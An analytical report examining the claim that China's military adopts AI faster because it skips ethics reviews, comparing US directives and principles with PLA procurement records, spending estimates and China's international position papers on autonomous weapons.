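# Does China's military face fewer AI ethics constraints than the US military?

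## The claim that China moves faster because it skips AI ethics

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Chinese planners use the term "intelligentization" for the stage of modernization in which the PLA builds AI into its weapons, intelligence work and command. The US military is trying to do much the same, and Americans have argued for years about which side will do it sooner. One recurring argument is that the PLA adopts AI faster because it has no ethics processes to slow it down.

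Nicolas Chaillan made a widely reported version of this claim in October 2021, just after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer. He told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". Faulconbridge reported for Reuters in *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* that Chaillan blamed slow innovation, the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the government on AI, and long ethical debates about the technology. Chaillan also said that Chinese companies had to work with their government and were investing heavily in AI without regard to ethics. In reporting that comment, Reuters quoted only the words "massive investment" and paraphrased the remark about ethics.

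Ethics does not seem to have been Chaillan's main grievance. In the September post announcing his resignation, he complained of bureaucracy and of officers with no IT experience running IT programmes, according to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer*. After the interview, he posted that the newspaper had misquoted him and wrote, "I never said we lost." He said the United States would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up now, and he still maintained that China already led in AI and cyber. The part of the post that Overt Defense quoted does not mention his remark about ethics.

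The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, as replying that Chaillan was "entitled to his views, of course" and that the department remained focused on advancing AI "in a responsible way". Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disputed the substance of Chaillan's claims. He told a conference some weeks later that nobody could match the US military in its tactical use of AI. He granted that China had a massive advantage in some kinds of data, chiefly data on its own citizens, but did not count that as a battlefield advantage. He also granted that the Pentagon was slow, and Government Executive's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* reports that he called this a cultural problem. It is hard to conclude much from the exchange,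 because Chaillan had just quit in anger, Groen was defending his own office, and neither offered a count of the systems in use on either side.

A more careful version of the argument was already in print. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body that advised Congress and the White House under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, issued its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of that report, sets out four judgments:

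- Militaries can use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons lawfully, provided a human commander or operator authorizes the use.
- Existing Pentagon procedures are capable of ensuring that US weapons of this kind are safe, reliable and lawfully used.
- There is "little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures".
- The United States should not support a global ban.

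The third judgment is about safeguards. The commissioners did not say that the competitors were moving faster or that weaker procedures would make them faster. They also did not treat American procedures as an obstacle, since the second judgment endorses them. "Little evidence" describes what Americans could see from outside, and a secretive military could have review procedures and still leave little evidence of them. Schmidt made a similar point to Axios in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, saying he was comfortable with his own military's procedures and "not comfortable that all the other countries have the same rules". The same report put the United States a few years ahead of China in AI, though at risk of losing the lead within a decade. So the Commission believed that China had weaker safeguards and was also behind.

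### The argument in 2026

By 2026 the argument had reached presidential directives. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Donald Trump wrote that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". Meanwhile, he wrote, America's competitors kept deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He did not name China or explicitly say that the lack of oversight had made anyone faster, but he implied a connection by linking the two claims with "meanwhile".

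On a podcast in March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the ethical restrictions that the AI company Anthropic placed on its chatbot Claude as an irrational obstacle. His reason, according to a wire report in The Republic, was that the military wants to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and other machines to compete with rivals like China "that could do the same". This concerns what China might do and is not evidence of what the PLA has fielded.

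His superior, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, had taken the opposite view of who was ahead. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his AI strategy of January 2026, which states that the US military "must build on its lead over our adversaries in integrating this technology". Hegseth attributed that lead to Trump's first term, so his claim, like Chaillan's, is not a neutral measurement. But it contradicts the view that China's freedom from ethics has already put the PLA ahead.

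### When a company refuses to sell

Michael's complaint was about Anthropic, a military supplier. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* in Arms Control Today. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it. Michael said he feared that a guardrail or refusal might take effect during an operation and leave troops exposed, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the podcast. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations and that military decisions belong to the government, according to SecurityWeek.

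Chaillan's complaint about Google was similar. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have computers analyse drone and satellite imagery, and Schmidt also thought this was a mistake. But a company that declines to sell, or sells with conditions, limits what a military can buy, whereas an ethics review is a rule that a military imposes on itself. The Pentagon could scrap all its own principles and still find a supplier unwilling. This is roughly what happened in early 2026, when Hegseth ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use" and a dispute with Anthropic followed. Likewise, when Chaillan said that Chinese companies must work with their government, he was describing the state's power over firms, which would be the same whether the PLA had strict ethics rules or none.

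Refusals like this can also be short-lived. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform of generative AI tools to its staff, and the first model on it was Google's Gemini. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* gives Michael's count of users as 80,000 that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. Google's reluctance, one of the three things Chaillan blamed in 2021, has plainly weakened.

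### What the US requirements are, and what is left of them

Two documents make up the core of what this report calls the US responsible-AI requirements. One is a set of five ethical principles that the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) adopted in February 2020. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) announced them. Under these principles, military AI is to be responsible (people stay answerable for it), equitable (its makers try to keep out unintended bias), traceable (others can audit how it works), reliable (it passes tests for a defined use) and governable (someone can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways).

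The other document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapons. Usually cited as Directive 3000.09, it was first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but senior officials must review them, with some exceptions. Anyone who authorizes or operates one must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, and any AI in the weapon must be consistent with the five principles. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits and would mostly help programme managers navigate the process.

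Both documents appear to still be in force in December 2026, though either could change. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and no new text seems to have come out since, so the 2023 version stands. Part of the new policy may never be public, because Trump also ordered a classified annex. Not everyone expects the update to loosen the rules. Michael Horowitz, the former official who handled the last revision, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Meanwhile, senators of both parties were pushing to write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

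The 2020 ethical principles survive in name, but officials have changed what they build on them. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, treats the principles as current. The department calls putting them into practice "Responsible AI", but under Hegseth's January strategy that label also means using models free from any usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth titled that passage "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to Defense One (2026).

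Practice had fallen behind well before that. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts the Pentagon listed in 2022 as necessary to carry out the principles were unfinished in April 2026. It also reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and that the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and four answered that no requirement for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026). The sample is small, since the department reports 378 projects, and the answers are self-reported. Still, the contrast between a rule-bound American military and an unbound Chinese one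 relies on American rules that are only partly in effect.

### Three claims in one

The argument contains three claims, which are that the PLA has fewer ethics constraints, that it adopts AI faster, and that the first explains the second. Someone can believe the first and reject the other two, as the Commission in effect did.

Showing that the PLA has fewer constraints would require comparing the rules on each side, whether they are binding, and whether people obey them. China has stated some rules of its own for military AI, so the comparison can't assume it has none. The comparison also depends on what counts as an ethics constraint. A commander who distrusts software, or a party official who fears losing control of it, may delay a project for years without any moral or legal rule being involved. Such obstacles affect how fast the PLA moves, but they aren't evidence that it has ethics processes.

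Comparing the two militaries' speed requires a measure that applies to both. Chaillan pointed to investment, but spending doesn't show that a unit is using the product. The buyer must ask for bids, award a contract, take delivery, test the system and train people to use it, and a project can fail at any of these stages. "Harnessed Lightning", a study of the PLA published in the same month as Chaillan's interview, draws on purchasing records, which track a project only as far as the contract. The comparison also needs to specify the kind of AI. A chatbot that drafts reports for office staff and a drone that picks its own targets both count as military AI, but only the drone comes under Directive 3000.09.

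The causal claim is the hardest to support, and its defenders have offered the least evidence for it. They would need cases in which an ethics review stopped or delayed a US programme, and a rough estimate of how many months it added compared with budgeting, contracting and ordinary testing. That record is not public. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the reviews under the new directive, but got no answer. When Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, he set out to fix an acquisition system that could not keep pace with technology, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, also describes "technical and structural challenges" that have held back the adoption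 of cheap drones. The administration does blame ethics too, as Defense One counts "responsible AI" among the "blockers" in the January strategy. But nobody has published an estimate of how much each factor contributes to the delay.

Ethics requirements could even speed adoption. The Pentagon argued for Responsible AI in 2022 on the grounds that soldiers hesitate to use systems they do not trust, so assurance speeds adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Defense News that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This argument, too, has no measurements behind it, but it does point to a problem with the claim that China moves faster because it skips AI ethics. Much of what the US requires is testing, which Trump's June memorandum keeps in place, and an army with no interest in ethics would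 still want to test whether its weapons hit the right target.

Hegseth eased the ethics rules in January 2026, but the jump in users of the Pentagon's AI platform is weak evidence that those rules had slowed American adoption. The platform opened a month before the strategy, and the directive on autonomous weapons never applied to office software. Better evidence would be the time an autonomous weapon takes to get from proposal to field before and after the directive changes, which the Pentagon has not published.

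## What Chinese military purchasing records show

The PLA says little about what its weapons can do, but it publicly announces many of its purchases. Its units and the state-owned companies that arm it post notices asking for bids and, later, naming the winners. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) used eight months of these notices to estimate how much AI the PLA buys and what it uses it for.

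A request for proposals (RFP) shows only what a buyer wants, and a contract award shows only what the buyer has agreed to buy.

### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

The study began with 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. About 21,000 of them announced equipment contracts, and 18,354 of those announcements were public, so they could give details such as the buyer, budget and winner. Notices marked confidential or secret gave little more than a title. The public awards ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones.

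To find AI contracts, the authors searched the contract names for 14 keywords, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent", "prediction" and "learning". This produced 523 hits, many of them false. For example, the Chinese word for "learning" also appears in contracts for military education, and "automatic" matched contracts for drilling equipment. The authors checked the hits by hand, removed 180 and kept 343.

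Those 343 contracts are a loose category that includes off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution. The notices give few technical details, and the authors say they could not tell how much machine learning, if any, went into the vehicles that suppliers called intelligent. A keyword search can also undercount, because it misses machine-learning projects whose names don't include the keywords.

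The authors then sorted the contracts by use:

| Use | Contracts | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
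| Other | 41 | 12% |

The sorting was partly guesswork. The authors' labels matched those of an AI research assistant in half of the cases at first and in 62% after a round of corrections.

Most of the purchases were fairly ordinary. The army ordered a self-driving tanker truck and a $275,000 "intelligent packaging system" for bullets, and another branch bought software to process foreign-language text. The more warlike purchases included a jamming drone and parts for drone swarms. Command software and target recognition ranked last, and a member of the research team argued in an op-ed, *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, that most of these systems seemed designed to support human decisions, not replace them. That conclusion needs some caution because Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that the PLA's most important command projects were probably secret, and they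 also found military-linked laboratories working on target recognition that could go into autonomous weapons.

The PLA's five service branches awarded 188 of the 343 AI contracts, and AI made up 5% of all their public equipment contracts. Among the other buyers, which include state arms companies and military academies, the share was about 1%. The largest single buyer of AI, with 82 contracts, was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles and satellites that is not part of the PLA. Components bought by a company like this reach the PLA only if they go into a product that the PLA then buys.

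### The $1.6 billion estimate

The best-known number in the study is its estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The calculation is short. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with detailed figures, 41% of the budget went on equipment, and the same share of the 2021 budget comes to about $86 billion. Then:

343 ÷ 18,354 = 1.9%

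1.9% × $86 billion = $1.6 billion

The second step is the weak one because it applies the 1.9%, a share of the *number* of contracts, to *money*. A contract for a warship and a contract for a box of ball bearings would count equally in that share. The step works only if the average AI contract costs about as much as the average equipment contract, and there is no particular reason to think it does.

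Prices are known for only 205 of the 343 AI contracts, and those contracts were small. They totaled $49 million, or about $240,000 each, and the most expensive cost $3 million. If the other 138 cost the same on average, all 343 would total about $82 million over eight months, or about $123 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the $1.6 billion estimate, so the rest has to come from spending that outsiders can't see.

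There is probably a lot of such spending. The authors expected the most expensive AI programmes to be secret, and noted that money for an emerging technology often goes into research before anyone can buy a finished product. They therefore described their figure as a minimum. Apart from any hidden spending, though, the figure depends heavily on which buyers the calculation uses. With the 5% share for the service branches, the same method would have given about $4.3 billion. It seems safest to conclude only what the authors did, that annual spending was in the low billions of dollars.

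### Whether the PLA outspends the US military on AI

The top of the $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion range comes from an earlier CSET estimate that China spent at most $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The range therefore runs from a rough estimate of equipment purchases to an upper limit on research spending.

Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their estimate of the Chinese military's AI spending with analysts' estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. They concluded that the two militaries' spending was likely on a par.

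Whether that is right depends on whether drones count as AI. American analysts usually count autonomy separately from AI, but the Chinese figure combines them, and 121 of the 343 Chinese contracts were for vehicles. The second row of the table shows the result without the vehicle contracts, $1.0 billion, which comes from repeating the original calculation with the remaining 222.

| What counts as AI | PLA | US military |
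|---|---|---|
| Drones on the Chinese side only | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| No drones on either side | about $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |
| Drones on both sides | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |

The PLA is clearly ahead only in the first row, where the two sides' figures cover different things. Without drones the two are about level, and with drones included on both sides the United States is probably ahead. I would not rely heavily on any row, because the Chinese figures all depend on the weak step above, and a dollar's worth of yuan also buys more in China than a dollar buys in America. Still, the study found rough parity in spending, so citing it as proof that China has pulled ahead is a misreading.

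### Who supplies the PLA

CSET later studied a larger sample of the records. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of bringing civilian companies and universities into defence work.

The new study's 2,857 awards are not directly comparable with the earlier 343, because it covers a longer period and uses a broader definition of AI, which includes data collection and processing. A comparison within the new sample is safer. The PLA published 1,039 of these awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%. (The study gives 16%, which does not match its own counts.) The total value rose by 12.5%. So the PLA was buying more AI, but the individual contracts were still small. The 2,090 with known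 prices came to $535.5 million, or roughly $256,000 each, close to the 2020 average.

In 2021 Fedasiuk and colleagues reported that most of the PLA's suppliers were private companies, while McFaul and colleagues reported that state-owned firms and research institutions lead. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from how the two studies counted.

The 2021 study counted 273 suppliers, of which 166 (61%) were private. Most suppliers had won only one contract, and no private firm had won more than four. The 2025 study ranked organisations with at least two contracts by the number they had won. It credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, which pushes large state groups up the ranking. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 through its institutes. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers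 were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties.

Most suppliers in the 2025 data were private firms, although the leading supplier was a state group. Of the 338 organisations that McFaul and colleagues ranked, 72% were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions. State firms won larger contracts, worth $242.9 million in total, compared with $100.8 million for the private firms. The number of private firms may be somewhat inflated because it is based on what companies disclosed about their owners, and Chinese companies are often opaque about ownership.

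In the 2025 sample, 3,789 organisations bid for AI contracts and fewer than half of them won one. McFaul and colleagues say organisations bid because a public contract can lead to more lucrative private ones and because registered military suppliers can get subsidies. This suggests that the PLA seldom needs to force anyone to work with it, at least for contracts of this kind. It doesn't show that a Chinese firm could safely refuse the PLA, so it doesn't disprove Chaillan's remark that Chinese companies have to work with their government. Having many willing sellers could also speed up the PLA's purchasing, whatever its ethics rules were.

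### Deadlines of three to six months

The best evidence in these records that the PLA moves fast comes from *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, focusing on those for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Many of the requests gave contractors only three to six months from signing to finish the work.

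This is very quick for military purchasing. The authors think the PLA is running many cheap trials to see what works, with low expectations for any one of them. The PLA also appears to be using public RFPs to reach commercial firms that have not sold to the military before. Some requests were ambitious, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

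But most of the projects had small budgets, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. A short deadline for experimental software is weak evidence of how long the PLA takes to field an autonomous submarine. The deadlines are also only what the buyer asked for, and an RFP does not record whether the contractor delivered late or delivered something useless. Probasco and colleagues say the RFPs do not show whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced, and they did not try to measure adoption.

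These deadlines are also limited evidence about ethics constraints because they cover only the time from when the contractor signs to delivery. An ethics or legal review could take place before or after that period without changing the deadline in the RFP.

The study also includes no American figure to compare with the three to six months. The fair comparison would be with small American prototype contracts, such as those of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms. Comparing a Chinese software trial with an American missile programme would mostly show how software and missiles differ.

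The PLA also has purchasing obstacles that are unrelated to ethics. Many of the RFPs require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies. The rule is not universal, since the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. American reformers complain about similar bureaucratic hurdles in the United States.

Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington respond to the PLA's pace by reforming defence acquisition, funding a wider range of research and making rapid experiments easier. They don't recommend dropping ethics requirements, and they want American commanders to "stay ahead in responsible AI adoption".

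### From a purchase to a weapon in use

Even an awarded contract may be for technology that is far from ready for combat. Several of the target-recognition contracts in the 2020 sample went to universities and institutes in the early stages of developing the technology, so the PLA was paying for research. In 111 of the 343 AI contracts, the notice did not identify the unit or company that would use the product.

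To show that the PLA has fielded a system, an analyst needs evidence beyond purchasing records. McFaul and colleagues give the example of the TB-001, a combat drone made by Sichuan Tengden. The PLA's Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, and those flights show that it has been fielded. Parades are weaker evidence, because they show that hardware exists but not how well it works or how many units have it. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes, for example, the autonomous combat aircraft and underwater drones that China paraded in Beijing in September 2025.

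Newer reports have the same limitation. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited purchasing records in which the PLA sought servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The records don't establish that a commander now uses those servers.

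### What the records leave out about ethics

None of these records can show whether the PLA carried out an ethics review. A typical award notice lists the product, buyer, price and winner, but not whether there was a legal or ethical review. An American contract announcement would not normally mention one either. So the omission is not evidence that the PLA skips reviews, and neither is a short deadline.

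The requests show some of what PLA buyers feel free to ask for. Probasco and colleagues found one for portable systems, for use in Tibet, that produce deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people). Evidently no rule stopped that buyer from publishing the request. This is some evidence that the PLA has fewer constraints, at least on propaganda aimed at people under Chinese rule, but not that it got the system sooner as a result.

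Other contracts suggest the PLA does pay for checks on its AI. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract to build an "uncertainty analysis module and verification environment" for deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think its likely purpose was to assess how robust certain systems are. Tsinghua University won another for software that generates deceptive virtual targets for drones, which could help the PLA find out when a drone's targeting fails. In the United States, this kind of work would count towards the responsible-AI requirements. The Chinese notices don't include the buyers' reasons, which may have been purely practical.

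## China's 2021 position paper on military AI and its limits

Purchasing records can't show whether the PLA reviews its AI on ethical grounds, but China has stated in writing what it thinks the rules for military AI should be. Its best-known statement is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' position paper on regulating military applications of AI. China submitted it in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

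The paper is short and addressed to all countries. Most of its demands take the form "countries need to", and none begins with "China will" or "the PLA must". It comes from the Foreign Ministry, which does not command the PLA. It is neither a treaty nor a military order, so it does not itself bind PLA engineers.

| Subject | What China asks of countries | Procedure, responsible body or consequence |
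|---|---|---|
| Strategic restraint | Refrain from "seeking absolute military advantage"; never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | None |
| International law | Make sure new weapons comply with the law of war; try to reduce collateral casualties | None, and no mention of a legal review |
| Human control | Keep weapons under human control; make efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time | None, and no definition of control |
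| Ethics | Follow "national or regional ethical norms"; hold humans finally responsible | An "accountability mechanism" and operator training, with nobody named to run them |
| Testing | Make AI more reliable; get better at assessing its security; avoid premature use of dangerous technology | "Tiered and categorized regulation", with no tiers given |

China's firmest demand in the paper is that weapons "must" be under human control, although countries need only try to make it possible to switch them off. The demand on ethics is looser, because each country is to follow its own norms, and China does not identify its own. China asks for "assessment" of AI security but never uses the word "testing", and an assessment need not include a trial of whether a weapon hits the right target.

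The five American principles are hardly more precise than the Chinese paper and largely overlap with it, covering human responsibility, reliability and a way to switch the system off. The larger difference is that the Pentagon also has Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons. The Chinese paper has no public companion document of that kind.

### A ban that would cover very little

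China has supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, but what that means depends on its definition. In April 2018 its diplomats told the CCW's expert group that they wanted to ban the use of such weapons, and did not include their development. A Chinese position paper from the same month listed five features that define them. In a working paper for the group, China (2022) kept the five features but used them to describe "unacceptable" weapons only:

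- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

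China suggested that governments could consider a legal ban on weapons with all five features, modelled on the CCW's existing protocol against blinding lasers. Requiring all five makes the category very narrow. An ordinary landmine operates without human control, can't be called off and kills whoever steps on it, but the ban wouldn't cover it because it doesn't learn. Commanders probably wouldn't want a weapon that did meet the definition, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal.

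In the same working paper, China says "acceptable" weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always be under human control. The weapons must comply with the law of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. China also says countries should regulate these weapons, with each choosing its own measures according to its "national situation".

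An operator might send a drone to search an area for armoured vehicles. If the drone identifies one with onboard software and attacks it without the operator's approval, it is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because it selects and engages a target with no further human action. This is true even if the operator could have recalled the drone at any moment before the strike.

The drone is lethal under the Chinese test, but whether it is fully autonomous is debatable because a person supervises it. It clearly lacks the other three features, since the operator can stop it, it looks only for armoured vehicles, and its software does not change in flight. So China's ban would not apply. The drone probably also counts as acceptable if the power to recall it amounts to human control. China does not say whether it does, and an operator with two seconds to react has much less control than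 one with ten minutes.

If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can recall the drone, so it is no longer under human control and can't be "acceptable". But it still searches only for armoured vehicles and still does not learn, so it isn't "unacceptable" either. China proposed banning unacceptable weapons and regulating acceptable ones, so neither rule would cover this drone. Jamming is common in war, so the case is realistic.

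China was open about wanting to keep most autonomous weapons. In its 2022 paper, China described autonomy as a way to make weapons more adaptable and more likely to survive, and warned that general prohibitions might undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities". The United States defines autonomous weapons much more broadly than China does but bans none of them, and the National Security Commission on AI also advised against a global ban. Neither government has offered to give up a weapon like the recallable drone.

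### Objecting officers and busy laboratories

"Harnessed Lightning" shows what Chinese officers and laboratories were saying and doing around the time of the position paper. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that people in the PLA and the defence industry disagreed about lethal autonomous weapons, as Americans do. The report came out two months before the position paper, so it can't show whether the PLA has lived up to that paper.

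Some of the objections were moral. In 2021, three PLA researchers responded to reports that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had autonomously attacked a person in Libya, writing that fully autonomous weapons involve "a lack of moral responsibility" and seriously challenge the law of war. Fedasiuk and colleagues say PLA officers often voice similar concerns. Others in the PLA were more optimistic, or thought war would become too fast for people to respond without fully automated systems. Liu Peng, a professor at a PLA university, noted in 2020 that most AI systems for combat decisions still had humans in the loop, and argued for building more machine learning into the process.

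Meanwhile, PLA laboratories were working on target recognition and fire control, which an autonomous weapon needs to find and attack a target. Computer vision was by far the most active part of the PLA's public AI research, and the share of PLA-sponsored papers on recognizing military targets rose every year. A state-run news outlet reported in 2020 that a laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology had made it a "lifelong pursuit" to give missiles a "super-powerful brain" for precision strikes. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy described deep learning as an effective way to make missiles more accurate.

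This research does not prove that China was building autonomous weapons. According to the study, target recognition is not a weapon by itself, and the same software can highlight a ship on a screen and leave the decision to a human. The published algorithms recognized targets with more than 80% accuracy, but many were trained only to find stationary objects in overhead images.

Fedasiuk and colleagues accuse China of showing a "Janus face" because it publicly calls for a ban on the weapons while preserving a legal defence for developing them. That seems a fair description of the diplomacy, but the laboratories' research does not contradict the policy, because the definition China put forward in 2018 leaves room for nearly all of it. The articles by officers who objected show that moral concern exists inside the PLA, but the study gives no case of a programme that was cancelled or delayed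 for ethical reasons.

### Rules inside the PLA

The clearest of China's public, binding rules is a treaty obligation. China is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whose Article 36 requires a government to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified that protocol, so its international obligation is weaker, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy, and its practice is better documented. China has said little in public about who carries out its reviews or whether they have ever blocked a weapon.

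China also has rules on research ethics. In 2023, ten Chinese bodies issued trial measures for ethics reviews in science and technology. One was the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the PLA's top command. Institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee. A second panel of experts also reviews some work, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. The measures are the nearest public Chinese equivalent to an ethics process for AI, but it is unclear how far they apply to secret weapons work.

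Regulations on testing military equipment, signed by Xi Jinping, took effect in February 2022. State media described a sequence of performance tests, then operational trials, then checks after the equipment enters service. The full text does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the regulations have special requirements for AI, such as testing software again after it has been retrained.

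Despite these gaps, the PLA may have further rules. It classified about a quarter of the purchasing notices in the 2020 sample, so it could well keep review procedures secret too. The United States also has secret rules, presumably including some in the classified annex to Trump's June memorandum. But a secret rule can't count as evidence of restraint, whereas outsiders can check whether a military keeps a public promise. Congress's auditors could report how unevenly the Pentagon was applying its AI principles because they could compare the published principles with practice. No independent body publishes audits of that kind on the PLA.

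### China and the United States in international talks since 2021

China's later statements follow the 2021 paper closely. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a submission to the UN that April, uses a new slogan, a "people-centered approach", and still says that weapons must be under human control. It adds one proposal that was missing in 2021, a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", but does not say who would set the levels. It again leaves laws and ethical guidelines to each country, and says that precautions should not hinder innovation.

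On international texts, the two governments have changed places to some extent:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
| Blueprint for action, second summit, Seoul, 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Abstained | Against |
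| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Did not vote against | Against |
| Declaration of the third summit, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

None of these texts is binding. The 2023 resolution did little more than ask for governments' views and a report, and the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that China still abstained. The 2025 resolution went a little further. It called on the CCW to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

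By then, Washington openly opposed such texts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted against both the resolution on AI in nuclear command and a broader one on military AI. France also voted against the nuclear text, which passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. China's position on nuclear weapons is less vague than most of its statements on AI, since Xi agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them.

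In September 2026, nearly 130 countries at the CCW talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do next. Before that meeting, the head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that only about a dozen states, including the United States, Israel and Russia, opposed a binding agreement (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

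The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 participating countries agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. They left open whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. China did not block the agreement, although it could have because the CCW works by consensus.

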